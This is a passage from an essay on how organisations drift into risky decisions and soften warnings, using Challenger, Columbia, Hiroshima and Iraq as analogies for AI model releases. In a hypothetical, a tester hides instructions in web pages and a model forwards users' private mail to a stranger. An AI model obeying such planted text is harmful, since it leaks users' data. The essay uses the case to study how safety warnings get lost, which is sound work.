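The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a moving baseline at NASA in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She called it the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to accept as normal what their own standards once ruled out. The joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets had rubber seals, called O-rings, which hot gas was not supposed to damage. Engineers found damage after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They studied it, concluded that the seals had enough margin, and accepted the risk. When later flights had worse damage, they judged it against the damage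 they had already accepted. Vaughan found the same sequence repeatedly: a warning sign, an official acknowledgement that the risk was higher, a review of the evidence, an official acceptance of the risk, and a launch.

NASA held formal reviews before its flights and kept extensive records of them. The engineers and managers Vaughan studied were mostly following the rules, so written approvals alone did not protect them. To notice that the baseline has shifted, someone has to compare a new request with the first approval as well as the latest one.

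Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, criticized the reasoning more harshly. NASA had claimed a safety factor of three because the damage to the seals was only a third as deep as the cut that made one fail in tests. Feynman objected that the design allowed for no such damage, so any damage meant something was wrong. He also compared relying on past successes to Russian roulette. Twenty-four shuttle flights had returned safely before Challenger's last one, but even if each flight had carried a 12% chance of disaster, 24 safe flights in a row would still have happened about one time in twenty.

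Vaughan's engineers had noticed the damage, but Jens Rasmussen, a Danish researcher on industrial safety, wanted to explain how work drifts towards danger when nobody notices anything. In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), he pictured daily work as moving within a space bounded by bankruptcy, an unbearable workload, and accidents. Managers avoid bankruptcy by demanding more for less money, and staff avoid overload by finding easier ways to do the job. Both tend to push the work towards accidents. People feel money and workload pressures every day, but they may not see how close an accident is until it happens. Extra layers of protection can hide the danger further, because staff can let one lapse without any visible effect.

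One of Rasmussen's examples was the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that left Zeebrugge in Belgium with its bow doors open in March 1987 and capsized, killing 193 people. The people who dealt with the ship's design, the harbour, the timetable and the daily running had each made choices that suited their own work, and none of them could easily see how those choices would combine.

AI developers face similar pressures, since thorough testing is slow and rivals can get ahead during a delay. The shorter safety checks that anonymous sources described to the *Financial Times* in 2025 would fit Rasmussen's model. Faster tests could also explain them, although the sources did call the testing less rigorous. The model does little to help distinguish these explanations because it gives no way to measure the distance to an accident. Investigators usually work out where the boundary was after an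 accident has happened.

### When preparation turns into expectation

A launch date often starts as a convenience for planning. In March, a product manager pencils in 1 June. Marketing staff book advertising, the support team hires temporary workers, and a partner firm schedules its own product for the same week. None of these people decided that the model should be released, but they all now depend on its release. When a tester asks in May for two more weeks, the tester seems to be disrupting everyone's plans, though the same request would have disrupted almost nothing in March.

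The default has also changed from stopping to proceeding, perhaps without anyone noticing. In March, the model would have stayed in the laboratory if nobody decided anything, but by late May it will be released unless somebody intervenes. The people who discuss the release have changed too, because by then the company has assembled a team whose whole job is to launch the product.

A company cannot avoid this build-up of commitments by refusing to prepare, because its users would suffer if it trained support staff only after the final approval. It can keep its freedom to stop by telling everyone that the date is conditional, but a partner who takes that seriously will prepare less or ask for better terms. Preparation, such as OpenAI's early party invitation for GPT-4o, does not prove that a company has lost that freedom.

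### Who has to prove what

Suppose testers think there is a 30% chance that a model has a serious flaw. If the people who want to release it must be 90% sure that it is sound, the model waits. If the people who object must be 90% sure that it is flawed, the model goes out on the same evidence. For any estimate between 10% and 90%, the outcome depends on who carries the burden of proof.

These rules imply very different ratios of harm to benefit. Releasing a model is worthwhile on average when the chance that it is flawed, times the harm it would then do, is smaller than the chance that it is sound, times the benefit it would then bring. A 10% limit on the chance of a flaw therefore makes sense if the harm would be nine times the benefit, and a 90% limit if the harm would be one ninth of the benefit. An organisation that reverses the burden of proof acts as though the harm had shrunk 81-fold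 relative to the benefit, even though the only change may be that time has passed.

The burden of proof usually shifts without anyone announcing it. Once the preparations are complete and the default is to proceed, anyone who wants to stop is asking for a change of plan, and colleagues naturally ask why they shouldn't go ahead instead of whether everything is ready. Objectors are badly placed to answer because the test that would settle the matter may not exist or may take longer than the days that remain. Before the Challenger launch, engineers who were worried about the cold found that they had to prove it was unsafe to fly. The expert testers who disliked OpenAI's sycophantic update had only an impression to set against favourable numbers.

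The burden of proof can also shift for good reasons. If a model has served millions of people for a year without serious trouble, somebody who wants to withdraw it should have to explain why. That record is much weaker evidence that the same model would be safe with new powers. But if supporters always carried the whole burden, a useful product could wait forever, because nobody can prove that a new system is completely safe.

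### The case for small steps

The political scientist Charles Lindblom gave the classic defence of incremental action in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959). He argued that officials facing complicated questions cannot follow the textbook method of listing every option, predicting every consequence and ranking every value. In his view, they do better to compare a few options that differ slightly from present policy. They know the present best, so they can predict the effects of a small change more easily. People who disagree about ultimate aims may still agree on a small change, and officials can correct it before going further if it turns out badly.

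Lindblom wanted officials to compare each option with the current situation, which in effect meant using a moving baseline. He accepted that they would overlook some consequences. He thought that in a democracy almost every interest has a watchdog that will complain, so officials can then correct the mistake. That safeguard is weaker inside a company, because the outsiders who might be harmed by its next release have no place in the meeting and may not know the release is coming.

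The policy scholar Yehezkel Dror replied in 1964 that Lindblom's method is suitable only when present policy is broadly satisfactory and neither the problems nor the means of dealing with them are changing much. Adding a few hundred users to a chat service that works well meets these conditions, but letting the same model read and send private mail does not, because experience with chat is little help in predicting what will happen next. This is true even if an engineer can make the change with one setting.

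A developer can also learn things from a gradual release that laboratory tests miss. OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in four sizes between February and November 2019. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) explains that the intervals gave the company and outside researchers time to study misuse before the next, larger version came out. OpenAI could not recall a version once it had published the weights, but if misuse turned up, it could still withhold the larger versions.

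Staged deployment works only if harm appears early and on a small scale, and somebody examines the results while the next step can still be refused or the last one reversed. The number of users limits what the developer can learn. Suppose 500 testers use a model for four weeks and none of them comes to serious harm. A statistical rule of thumb is that after *n* trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/*n*, which here is 3/500, or 0.6%. Among 40,000 users, that rate would mean 240 people harmed. A clean trial of this size can therefore rule out common harms but not rare ones. Even that assumes later users will resemble the testers, and 500 people who have signed an agreement with the developer are likely to include few criminals.

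## Two government cases: the atomic bomb in 1945 and the Iraq war in 2003

Historians can read far more about the first use of the atomic bomb than about any AI release, because the American government has opened its committee minutes, secret memos and officials' diaries. They still disagree about whether President Harry Truman decided to use it. The evidence on the Iraq war comes more from what officials said afterwards. There is less doubt that President George W. Bush made a choice, but it is hard to say when.

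### What Truman inherited

In 1941, President Franklin Roosevelt started the Manhattan Project, the secret programme to build an atomic bomb, fearing that Germany would build one first. *The Atomic Bombings Reconsidered* (Bernstein, 1995) reports that the advisers who knew about the project wrote "when it is used" in their memos and never "if it is used". Bernstein found only two occasions in almost four years when Roosevelt expressed any doubt. In September 1944, he and Winston Churchill agreed that they might use the bomb against Japan "after mature consideration". Four days later, Roosevelt wondered aloud about demonstrating the bomb in America and then using it as a threat. His science adviser, Vannevar Bush, forgot the remark when he wrote up the meeting and added it to another memo a day later.

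Nobody seems to have set a date for the "mature consideration". The same month, the air force created a unit of 1,750 men to practise dropping atomic bombs.

Truman became president on 12 April 1945 and got his first full briefing about the bomb on 25 April from Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the project. Groves brought a 23-page report in which he wrote that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan". The meeting lasted at most 45 minutes, and in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, Wellerstein doubts that anyone could have absorbed so much new material that quickly. In *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*, an annotated collection of the documents, Burr (2005) notes that the plans for using the bomb "had already crystallized".

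### How far the objections travelled

In May, Stimson assembled the Interim Committee, a group of senior officials and scientists, to recommend policy on the bomb. On 31 May it agreed that the United States could not warn the Japanese, and that the best target would be a vital war plant "closely surrounded by workers' houses". Yet Bernstein points out that neither Stimson's agenda that day nor the committee's formal mandate included how to use the bomb.

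The committee members also discussed a harmless demonstration, though they later disagreed about whether this happened in the morning, over lunch or in the afternoon. They rejected it because the bomb might fail, the Japanese might attack the plane or move prisoners of war into the area, and Japan's military leaders might not be impressed. According to the Nuclear Museum, Groves later said that the committee's purpose was "not so much to obtain its advice" as to influence how the American people and foreign leaders would see the matter.

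General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, had suggested a more limited use of the bomb two days earlier. He told Stimson that the first target should be a military installation, perhaps a naval base, and that civilians should have ample warning before any attack on a manufacturing area. Marshall had ample access to decision-makers, but the committee did not adopt his proposal when it met.

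The scientists had less access. James Franck, a physicist at the project's Chicago laboratory, chaired a group that recommended demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island. They argued that a surprise attack would start an arms race and make international control of the weapon much harder. Franck took their report to Washington on 12 June, but one of Stimson's aides falsely told him that Stimson was away, so he presented it to an assistant. Arthur Compton, who directed the laboratory, urged Stimson to study the report but attached a note criticising the group for ignoring the lives that the bomb might save.

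Compton then helped to answer it as a member of the Interim Committee's scientific panel, with Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence. On 16 June the panel wrote that it could propose no demonstration "likely to bring an end to the war". Nobody had asked for similar assurance that destroying a city would end the war, so the burden of proof fell on the demonstration. Oppenheimer later admitted, "We didn't know beans about the military situation." He also recalled that the demonstration had not received much attention that weekend.

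The Nuclear Museum considers it uncertain whether Stimson ever saw the Franck Report. He did receive a summary of its main arguments in a memo of 26 June from his assistant George Harrison, which is included in Burr's collection. The Interim Committee had already reaffirmed its advice on 21 June. At that meeting it also recommended revoking an agreement under which Britain and the United States each needed the other's consent to use the bomb. Revoking it would have removed one of the few formal opportunities for anyone outside Washington to refuse.

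Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the navy, sat on the committee. In a memo of 27 June he asked for a "preliminary warning" to Japan, and Harrison passed it to Stimson the next day. The historian Gar Alperovitz cites evidence that Bard then raised the matter with Truman, who replied that he had already examined it thoroughly. If so, Truman considered a warning and rejected it, which is close to a real decision. But Bernstein notes that Bard later denied meeting Truman, and the White House appointment logs support his denial.

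Leo Szilard, another Chicago physicist, tried to reach Truman directly. About 68 scientists signed his petition of 17 July, which asked the president to publish detailed surrender terms and warned of an arms race. It did not explicitly reject military use of the bomb. Truman had already left for the Allied conference in Potsdam, Germany, and never saw the petition.

### The order of 25 July

The order seems to have been put in writing because the air force's commanders did not want to take responsibility for the first atomic attack on a city without formal authority. Groves drafted it, Marshall and Stimson approved the text from Potsdam, and General Thomas Handy, standing in for Marshall in Washington, signed it. Truman did not sign it, so the Department of Energy's statement that he "of course, provided the ultimate authorization" is an inference from his office, though a reasonable one.

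Handy directed General Carl Spaatz to drop the first bomb on Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata or Nagasaki as soon as the weather allowed after about 3 August. The next paragraph of the *Official Bombing Order, July 25, 1945* (1945) reads, "Additional bombs will be delivered on the above targets as soon as made ready". The default was therefore to use each additional bomb once the project staff had it ready, without further approval from Washington.

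On 9 August, three days after Hiroshima, a crew took off with the second bomb, heading for Kokura. Various problems ruled that city out, so they bombed Nagasaki, immediately killing at least 39,000 people. Truman may not have expected a second attack so soon. A telegram he saw on 24 July gave 6 August as the approximate date for the first bomb "of tested type" and 24 August for the second. It left out a bomb of another, untested type that would be ready at nearly the same time as the first. Anyone who didn't notice that the dates covered only the tested type would have expected one attack in early August and then a gap of more than two weeks.

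Bernstein and the historian Martin Sherwin argue that the government could have avoided the attack on Nagasaki if leaders in Washington had kept control of each bomb instead of delegating it to Groves. Robert Maddox replies that Japanese hardliners would have explained away a single explosion. Even if Maddox is right, somebody could have put this argument to Truman between 6 and 9 August, but the order made that unnecessary.

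### The instruction to stop

On 10 August, Groves (1945) told Marshall that the project had gained four days in manufacture, so the next bomb should be ready for the first suitable weather after 17 or 18 August. Marshall wrote at the bottom of the memo, "It is not to be released over Japan without express authority from the President." That afternoon, Truman told his cabinet that he had given orders to stop the atomic bombing. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, wrote in his diary that Truman found the thought of killing another 100,000 people "too horrible" and disliked killing "all those kids".

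This was arguably Truman's clearest recorded choice about using the bomb. Marshall and Wallace had separate reasons to write it down, and their notes agree. From then on, a third bomb could not be dropped without the president's approval. Still, neither record is in Truman's handwriting, and it is unclear exactly when Marshall saw the memo or what Truman had said to him. Truman also did not rule out further attacks. Japan was already moving towards surrender, so he gave up less by pausing than he would have a week earlier.

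Truman's decision to spare Kyoto is the main competing example of a presidential choice. Groves wanted Kyoto, Japan's old capital, as the first target. In an interview, Groves (1963) recalled asking Stimson to reconsider six to twelve times, and Stimson refused every time. Stimson raised the matter with Truman on 24 July, and Truman agreed emphatically. An entry in Truman's own hand from the next day makes this better evidence of a presidential choice than anything from 10 August.

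But the two men described different choices. Stimson wanted to avoid bitterness that might push Japan towards the Soviet Union after the war. Truman wrote that the target would be "a purely military one" and that he had told Stimson to aim at soldiers and sailors, "not women and children". In May, the committee choosing the targets had decided to aim for the centre of each city. *The Burden of the Bomb*, The Cipher Brief's review of Wellerstein's book, calls Truman's assent to the target list "deciding without actually choosing". Truman did at least know what would happen if he gave the instruction to stop.

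### Did Truman decide to use the bomb?

Groves wrote in his memoirs that Truman's decision was "one of noninterference". Wellerstein warns that Groves's later recollections are self-justifying, and Groves had obvious reasons to present the bombing as the natural result of his own well-run project. In the 1963 interview, Groves said that nobody at the top of the project had ever questioned using a working bomb, but also that the decision was the president's. Perhaps he saw no conflict between the two, since the plan would go ahead unless the president intervened.

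Bernstein reaches a similar conclusion from better evidence, including the memos from Roosevelt's time, the committees' minutes and Stimson's diary. He concludes that Truman "never questioned" the assumption that he should use the bomb. Wellerstein goes further, arguing that Truman took no part in the decision. He relies mainly on Truman's journal, Stimson's diary entry about Kyoto and the records of 10 August. In his reading, Truman sincerely believed that Hiroshima was a military base and learned otherwise only on 8 August.

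Wellerstein acknowledges that most scholars read the journal differently, and an earlier entry in Stimson's diary is evidence against his reading. On 6 June, Stimson told Truman he feared that the air force would leave Japan "so thoroughly bombed out" that the new weapon would lack "a fair background to show its strength". Truman laughed and said he understood. He presumably meant that he knew the bomb was intended for a place large enough to make the destruction impressive. But Truman may have forgotten the conversation by late July, or never connected it with the list of targets.

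Alperovitz and Sherwin hold that Truman made "a real decision" by choosing among forms of diplomacy and warfare. Alperovitz points to a memo of 13 June in which Joseph Grew, the acting secretary of state, urged Truman to tell Japan that it could keep its emperor. He also cites intercepted Japanese cables from July, which he thinks showed Truman that Japan might surrender on easier terms. He argues from the diaries of Stimson and the diplomat Joseph Davies that Truman hoped the bomb would strengthen him against the Soviet Union. Other historians, including Richard Frank and Bernstein, read the later cables as evidence that Japan was still far from surrender.

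The more traditional view is also that Truman made the decision, but for another reason. The U.S. Army's official history states that he made it, that "there was never any doubt of that", and that he took full responsibility. In a speech for an audience of journalists that December, Truman wrote that "the President had to decide". But the bombing was famous by then, and he could hardly have told them that he had let it happen. His journal entry of 25 July is better evidence because he wrote it before the attack. It records his instructions about how to use the bomb, so he had already accepted that he was going to use it.

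These historians are partly answering different questions. Truman knew the bomb was coming, made choices about the surrender terms with that in mind, and had the authority and a real option to stop it, so he was responsible for its use. But he could be responsible without being asked whether to use it, and there is no surviving record of a meeting where someone asked him and he answered.

Such an exchange could have gone unrecorded. On 18 June, Truman met his military chiefs to review the planned invasion of Japan, and the minutes refer to "certain other matters", which probably included the bomb. John McCloy, Stimson's assistant secretary, later recalled proposing that they offer to let Japan keep its emperor and, if that failed, tell Japan about the weapon. In another account, he raised the subject by asking, "Why not use the bomb?" The two accounts describe very different conversations,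 and no known document shows which one took place.

### Iraq and the missing meeting

The political scientist James Pfiffner has written two accounts of how the Bush administration went to war in Iraq. The earlier one, *Policy Making in the Bush White House* (Pfiffner, 2008), begins by contrasting the deliberations over Afghanistan and Iraq. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Bush and his war cabinet compared three ways of striking al-Qaeda in Afghanistan: cruise missiles, missiles with bombers, and soldiers on the ground. On Iraq, Pfiffner found many meetings about tactics and operations but none at which the full National Security Council debated whether to go to war.

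*President Bush and the Invasion of Iraq* (Pfiffner, 2018) describes the decision to invade as "incremental and fragmented". On 17 September 2001, Bush secretly ordered the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, to begin planning to depose Saddam Hussein. In December he told General Tommy Franks to work on war plans, which surprised Franks because the war in Afghanistan was not yet won. The military then began diverting people and equipment from Afghanistan. In March 2002, Bush told his national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, "We're taking him out."

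In July 2002 Richard Haass, the State Department's director of policy planning, asked Rice whether the administration really wanted to put Iraq first. In an account published the following year, he said she had told him, "essentially, that that decision's been made, don't waste your breath". Haass was paraphrasing, and Rice may have wanted to end an unwelcome conversation. But a secret British document from the same month contains a similar report from Richard Dearlove, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, after talks with American officials: "Military action was now seen as inevitable." Dearlove was describing an expectation, and people can expect a war without knowing when, or whether, anyone decided to start it.

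Paul Pillar, the intelligence official responsible for the region, later wrote that there had been "no meeting, no policy-options paper, no showdown in the Situation Room". George Tenet, the director of the CIA, agreed that there had never been a serious debate. Both had some reason to favor this account, since the intelligence agencies took much of the blame for the false claims about Iraq's weapons. Pillar was also careful to say that no process was "visible at the time", so there may have been one that he did not see.

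The contrary view is that Bush did decide, but without a formal debate. He told Rumsfeld his final decision, then the Saudi ambassador, and only then his own secretary of state, Colin Powell, in a 12-minute meeting on 13 January 2003. He later said of Powell, "I didn't need his permission." He was right that he didn't need it within the executive branch, and Congress had authorised him to go to war in October 2002. Pfiffner does not really dispute this account, since he also treats the war as Bush's decision and objects to how Bush made it.

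This argument is stronger for Bush than for Truman, because Bush told people that he had decided, but it doesn't establish when. Pfiffner thinks Bush had probably made up his mind early in 2002. If so, the main question was already settled when Congress voted and the United Nations sent weapons inspectors. If Bush decided in January 2003, Rice relied on a decision he had not yet made when she turned Haass away six months earlier. Bush may also have intended war from early 2002 but remained willing to change his mind. Haass could have learned from a dated record which of these was true while it still mattered.

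The disbanding of Iraq's army fits the idea of a missing decision better than the war itself does. At a National Security Council meeting on 10 March 2003, Bush heard a briefing on plans to keep the army, and his advisers generally agreed that it was essential to security after the war. In May, Paul Bremer, who ran the occupation, reversed the council's decision and disbanded the army. Pfiffner concludes that this reversal happened without a conscious decision by Bush, and notes that many of those involved later tried to deflect responsibility.

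### Records, refusal and dissent

Officials in both cases wrote a great deal about how to carry out the plan but very little about whether to do it. In 1945 they recorded the choice of cities, the height of the explosion and the weather. No rule required Truman to put his decision in writing, whereas presidents must now sign a written finding before a covert operation. In 2002, Bush's staff and generals produced war plans, and Congress passed a public resolution that permitted him to go to war but left the choice to him.

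Refusal stayed practical for longer in 1945 than in 2003. Stimson and Truman took Kyoto off the list a day before the order went out, and Truman stopped the third bomb with about a week to spare. But refusing had become politically riskier. James Byrnes, later Truman's secretary of state, had warned Roosevelt of "relentless investigation" if the project failed after costing nearly $2 billion. In Iraq, turning back became harder militarily and diplomatically at the same time. By the time Bush spoke to Powell in January 2003, troops were moving into place, and Bush had publicly promised to disarm Saddam with or without the United Nations. Turning back would have been much easier in July 2002, when Haass raised the question.

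Franck himself reached only an assistant, and the Interim Committee had already reaffirmed its advice by the time Harrison summarised the arguments of Franck's group for Stimson. Haass's objection got no further than Rice. Powell spent two hours with Bush on 5 August 2002 and warned him that an invasion would make the United States responsible for 25 million people. He also persuaded Bush to seek the approval of the United Nations, which changed how the administration approached the war but did not prevent it. Marshall's suggestion in 1945 of a naval base as the first target was also about how to use the bomb. Advisers close to a leader may find it easier to argue about the method than to ask whether to go ahead, though two examples are not enough to establish that.

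Much of this evidence comes from people who already knew how events turned out. Oppenheimer spoke about the demonstration in 1954, and Groves gave his interview about 18 years after the war. Haass spoke sooner, but by then the argument over Iraq was public and bitter. The diaries and memos of 1945 are more reliable, although Stimson also chose what to put in his.

Hiroshima and Iraq are also notorious, so scholars have searched for a moment of decision far more thoroughly than they would for an ordinary policy. American planes killed about 80,000 civilians in Tokyo on the night of 9 March 1945, and a similar search there might find even less sign of a presidential choice. The two cases also can't show how often leaders skip a formal decision and get a good result. Pfiffner's comparison with Afghanistan helps a little, because it involves the same president and many of the same advisers, but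 he chose that example too, and Bush was under pressure in that case to respond to a recent attack.

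## How objections are weakened before they reach the person who decides

Neither Haass nor Franck got to put his case to the person in charge. An objection can also weaken as it passes up an organisation, so that the person who decides hears something much milder than the specialist meant.

### One warning on its way up

Suppose a tester at an AI company is trying out a model that can read web pages and send email. She hides instructions in 40 web pages, and on three of them the model forwards the user's private mail to a stranger. She thinks the company should not connect the model to anyone's mail until somebody understands why.

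An employee who thinks a launch should wait may weaken her own warning before anyone else sees it. If the launch is two weeks away, she has only three failures to show, and she wants people to listen to her next time, she may report the failures and leave out her opinion that the launch should wait. James Thomson, who had worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House, called the last of these motives the "effectiveness trap" in *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968). He wrote that officials kept quiet about the war to save their influence for a later argument that would matter more. Self-censorship happens outside government too. When Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees in several industries, 85% remembered at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The sample is small, and the figure doesn't show how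 often each of them kept quiet.

Next, the tester's team leader has to fit a dozen reports onto one page. He writes that the model fails "about 7%" of the time. The next reader isn't told that, with 40 trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 20%, or that the tester was only guessing at what a criminal would put on a web page. James March and Herbert Simon, in *Organizations* (1958), called this uncertainty absorption. People draw a conclusion from evidence and pass on only the conclusion, so anyone further up has to trust them. March and Simon considered this normal, since nobody could run a large organisation while reading all the raw data, but they saw that it gives a lot of power to whoever writes the summary.

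The programme manager reads "about 7%" and asks what would bring it down. An engineer suggests a filter that strips hidden text from web pages, and the agenda item becomes "improve hidden-text filter". The filter would be useful, but the tester had doubted whether the model should handle mail at all, and managers further up will now see only a technical detail. The release manager then finds a resolved ticket from the previous model, also about hidden text, and merges the two. The chief executive's briefing lists a known issue with a fix under way.

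If a warning passes through four levels of managers and each level has a 70% chance of passing it on intact, the chance that it reaches the top intact is about 24% (0.7⁴). To get 80% of warnings through intact, each level would have to pass on about 95%. With each level still at 70%, cutting the levels from four to two would raise the chance to 49%. Giving the tester a second, separate route of four levels would raise it to about 42%, because a warning would fail to arrive intact only if both routes failed. These calculations treat each loss as independent, which is probably too optimistic because a warning that somebody has already softened is easier for the next person to drop.

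Some filtering is necessary. If testers raise 300 concerns before a release, a chief executive who gets all 300 in full may well miss the serious one. But managers judge which concerns are serious partly by how worried the specialist sounds, so a tester who leaves out her opinion makes their judgment harder.

An objection can also reach the person who decides unchanged and still carry little weight because everyone expected it. Thomson wrote that the Johnson administration domesticated its dissenters. George Ball, who had warned Johnson in 1965 about the cost of the war, became the in-house devil's advocate. His colleagues asked for his views from time to time, which let him feel he had done his duty and let them feel they had heard the other side, and the escalation went on. Johnson would greet another doubter, his aide Bill Moyers, with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson was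 a dissenter himself and wrote from memory, so he may have been too hard on the people who disagreed with him.

Discounting a habitual objector can be reasonable, but only when the listener has nothing else to go on. If an adviser objects to 95% of bad plans and 90% of good ones, an objection multiplies the odds that a plan is bad by only about 1.06. If another adviser objects to half the bad plans and 5% of the good ones, an objection multiplies those odds by ten. Ball, however, gave detailed reasons, which Johnson's other advisers could have judged on their merits.

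### The Challenger teleconference

The space shuttle programme had four formal levels. Contractors at Level IV certified the parts they made. Project managers at Level III, many of them at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, reported to Arnold Aldrich, the programme manager at Level II. Aldrich reported to Jesse Moore, the head of space flight, at Level I.

On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol in Utah, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, learned that the forecast for Challenger's launch in Florida the next morning was 26°F (−3°C). The rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints had never flown below 53°F (12°C). After the flight at that temperature, engineers had found thick black soot where hot gas had blown past the first of two seals. Cold rubber is stiff and slow to fill a gap. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, compared using it as a seal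 to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack.

The warning became less clear almost at once. According to the report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, Thiokol raised the problem with Marshall in a call at 5:45 that evening. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, heard a recommendation to delay and suggested alerting Aldrich. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, on the same call, heard only "some questions and issues". Reinartz later confirmed that he had decided not to take the matter to Level II.

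A longer teleconference began at about 8:45. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson presented their charts, and Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching with the seals below 53°F. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled by the recommendation but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that NASA might have to wait until April to fly. Joe Kilminster, Thiokol's vice president for the boosters, said at that point that he could not recommend a launch either.

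The engineers' case had a weakness. Marshall's staff asked Boisjoly to put a number on his concern, and he had none, like OpenAI's expert testers before the GPT-4o update of April 2025. Another flight, at 75°F, had also come back with soot behind a seal, so temperature did not seem to explain everything. The engineers could have made a stronger argument by counting the undamaged flights too, which the commission later did but nobody on the call seems to have done. All four flights with joints at 63°F or colder had signs of heat damage to the seals, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or warmer.

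Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line to confer, and Thiokol's staff took about thirty. Around ten engineers were in the room. Jerald Mason, the senior executive, opened by saying they had to make a management decision. Thompson walked up to the managers and sketched the joint again, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Both stopped when they saw they were not persuading the managers. Then Mason, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth manager, Calvin Wiggins, made the decision among themselves, and Mason told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund and Mason remembered a calm discussion of the facts. Mason cited tests in which a seal had held even with large pieces cut out of it. Boisjoly remembered that no engineer had spoken in favour of launching.

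Meanwhile, Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior man at the launch site in Florida, was arguing with Mulloy and Reinartz for a delay. But an earlier remark of his had done his side some harm. He had said that cold was bad for both seals but worse for the first, because a pressure test before launch pushes the second seal into the right position and the first into the wrong one. McDonald told the Presidential Commission that this was a "good news-bad news comment", but some listeners apparently took only the good news from it. They treated the remark as support for launching because it implied that the second seal would hold.

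Kilminster came back on the line at about 11 p.m. and read out a recommendation to launch. Reinartz asked for further comments, and nobody offered any. Witnesses disagreed about how much pressure NASA had applied. McDonald told the Presidential Commission that Thiokol "was directed to reassess" its data. Mulloy denied this and said that Thiokol had asked for the break in the call.

Hardy wanted the new recommendation in writing. McDonald recounts in his memoir, *Truth, Lies, and O-Rings* (2009), that he refused to sign it, although he was the company's representative on site, and that Kilminster signed it in Utah instead. Mulloy testified that he knew of no request for McDonald to sign, and that one would have been odd because Kilminster signed all such documents. McDonald then gave two more reasons to wait: ice on the launch pad and high seas where ships were to recover the boosters. He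 said he would not want to explain this launch to a board of inquiry, and the NASA managers told him it was not his concern.

Mulloy and Reinartz did pass on his lesser worries. At about 11:30 p.m. they telephoned Aldrich about the ships and the ice, but did not mention the seals. At 5 a.m. they told William Lucas, the director of Marshall, that Thiokol had raised a concern and that everyone had resolved it. Lucas knew that some people at Thiokol had first opposed a launch below 53°F, but he had no formal part in the launch decision, and he told neither Aldrich nor Moore. The management team met at 9 a.m. and discussed the ice. Challenger lifted off at 11:38 a.m. and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing its crew of seven.

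Moore, Aldrich, launch director Gene Thomas and the head of the Kennedy Space Center all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. Thomas said that NASA would not have launched if they had known. His statement is weak evidence because anyone would say so after a disaster, but before the launch Hardy had refused to overrule the contractor, which suggests that a plain "no" from Thiokol carried weight.

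Unlike many of the AI releases described earlier, this launch had a signed approval, and parts of it were candid. In his fax, Kilminster admitted that the seals would be 20°F colder than on any earlier flight, that they would be harder and slower to close, and that more gas might get past them. Lucas was reassured when he read the fax, which did not mention that Thiokol had recommended the opposite two hours earlier or that its engineers still disagreed.

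The earlier paperwork left out even more. After a badly damaged joint in 1985, Mulloy had placed a formal restriction on launches and then waived it for six flights in a row. Moore and Aldrich did not know this. His office did not classify seal damage as an anomaly, so it sent Aldrich no anomaly reports about it. The commission found no mention of the O-ring problem in several inches of readiness documents. As with the tester's merged ticket, once people had classed the damage as a problem they understood, they no longer had to report it.

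Diane Vaughan, whose study of the launch introduced the idea of the normalisation of deviance, did not accept that Mulloy had hidden anything. No launch rule covered the temperature of the joints, and Thiokol had eventually agreed to the launch, so under NASA's procedures he had nothing to report. Mulloy said much the same in his own defence. If they are right, more honest managers would not have helped, because NASA required managers to report problems that were still open, and an argument counted as closed once it ended in agreement, however grudging.

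### Columbia's missing pictures

Seventeen years later, on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank and hit the left wing 82 seconds after launch. Engineers saw it on film the next day, but no camera had a clear view of the damage. In its report that August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board identified three separate attempts to get the military to photograph the wing in orbit. The head of the group that studied launch films made one, and a contractor's manager made another on behalf of the team assessing the damage. Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who helped lead that team, made the third by emailing his engineering manager to ask whether NASA could "petition (beg)" for outside help.

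Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, heard of the requests on 22 January and asked other managers whether they had a requirement for the pictures. None did, but she did not ask the damage assessment team. NASA then withdrew its request, although the Defense Department had begun to act on it. The engineers had sent their requests through their own departments instead of the mission's chain of command, so managers thought the pictures were something engineers wanted rather than something the flight needed. The engineers also could not show that the pictures were mandatory, because only pictures could show how bad the damage was.

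Rocha wrote an email calling the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". He printed it and showed it to a colleague, but never sent it.

The team went ahead without pictures, using a computer model that engineers had built for much smaller debris. One of its slides gave the estimated size of the foam as 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times the 3 cubic inches in the test data. This comparison was near the bottom of the slide, under a title suggesting that the model's estimates were cautious. On 24 January, another manager gave Ham's team a short spoken summary, and the managers concluded that the damage needed only repair after landing. Columbia broke up on its way home on 1 February, killing its seven astronauts.

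Ham had remarked that the crew could do little about a damaged wing, but nobody had tested that belief. If it was true, it was a good reason not to take the pictures, because they could not have changed what anyone did. The board later asked NASA to work out what it could have done, and found that a rescue by the shuttle Atlantis would have been difficult but feasible if the damage had been discovered early enough.

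### What groups do with facts and dissenters

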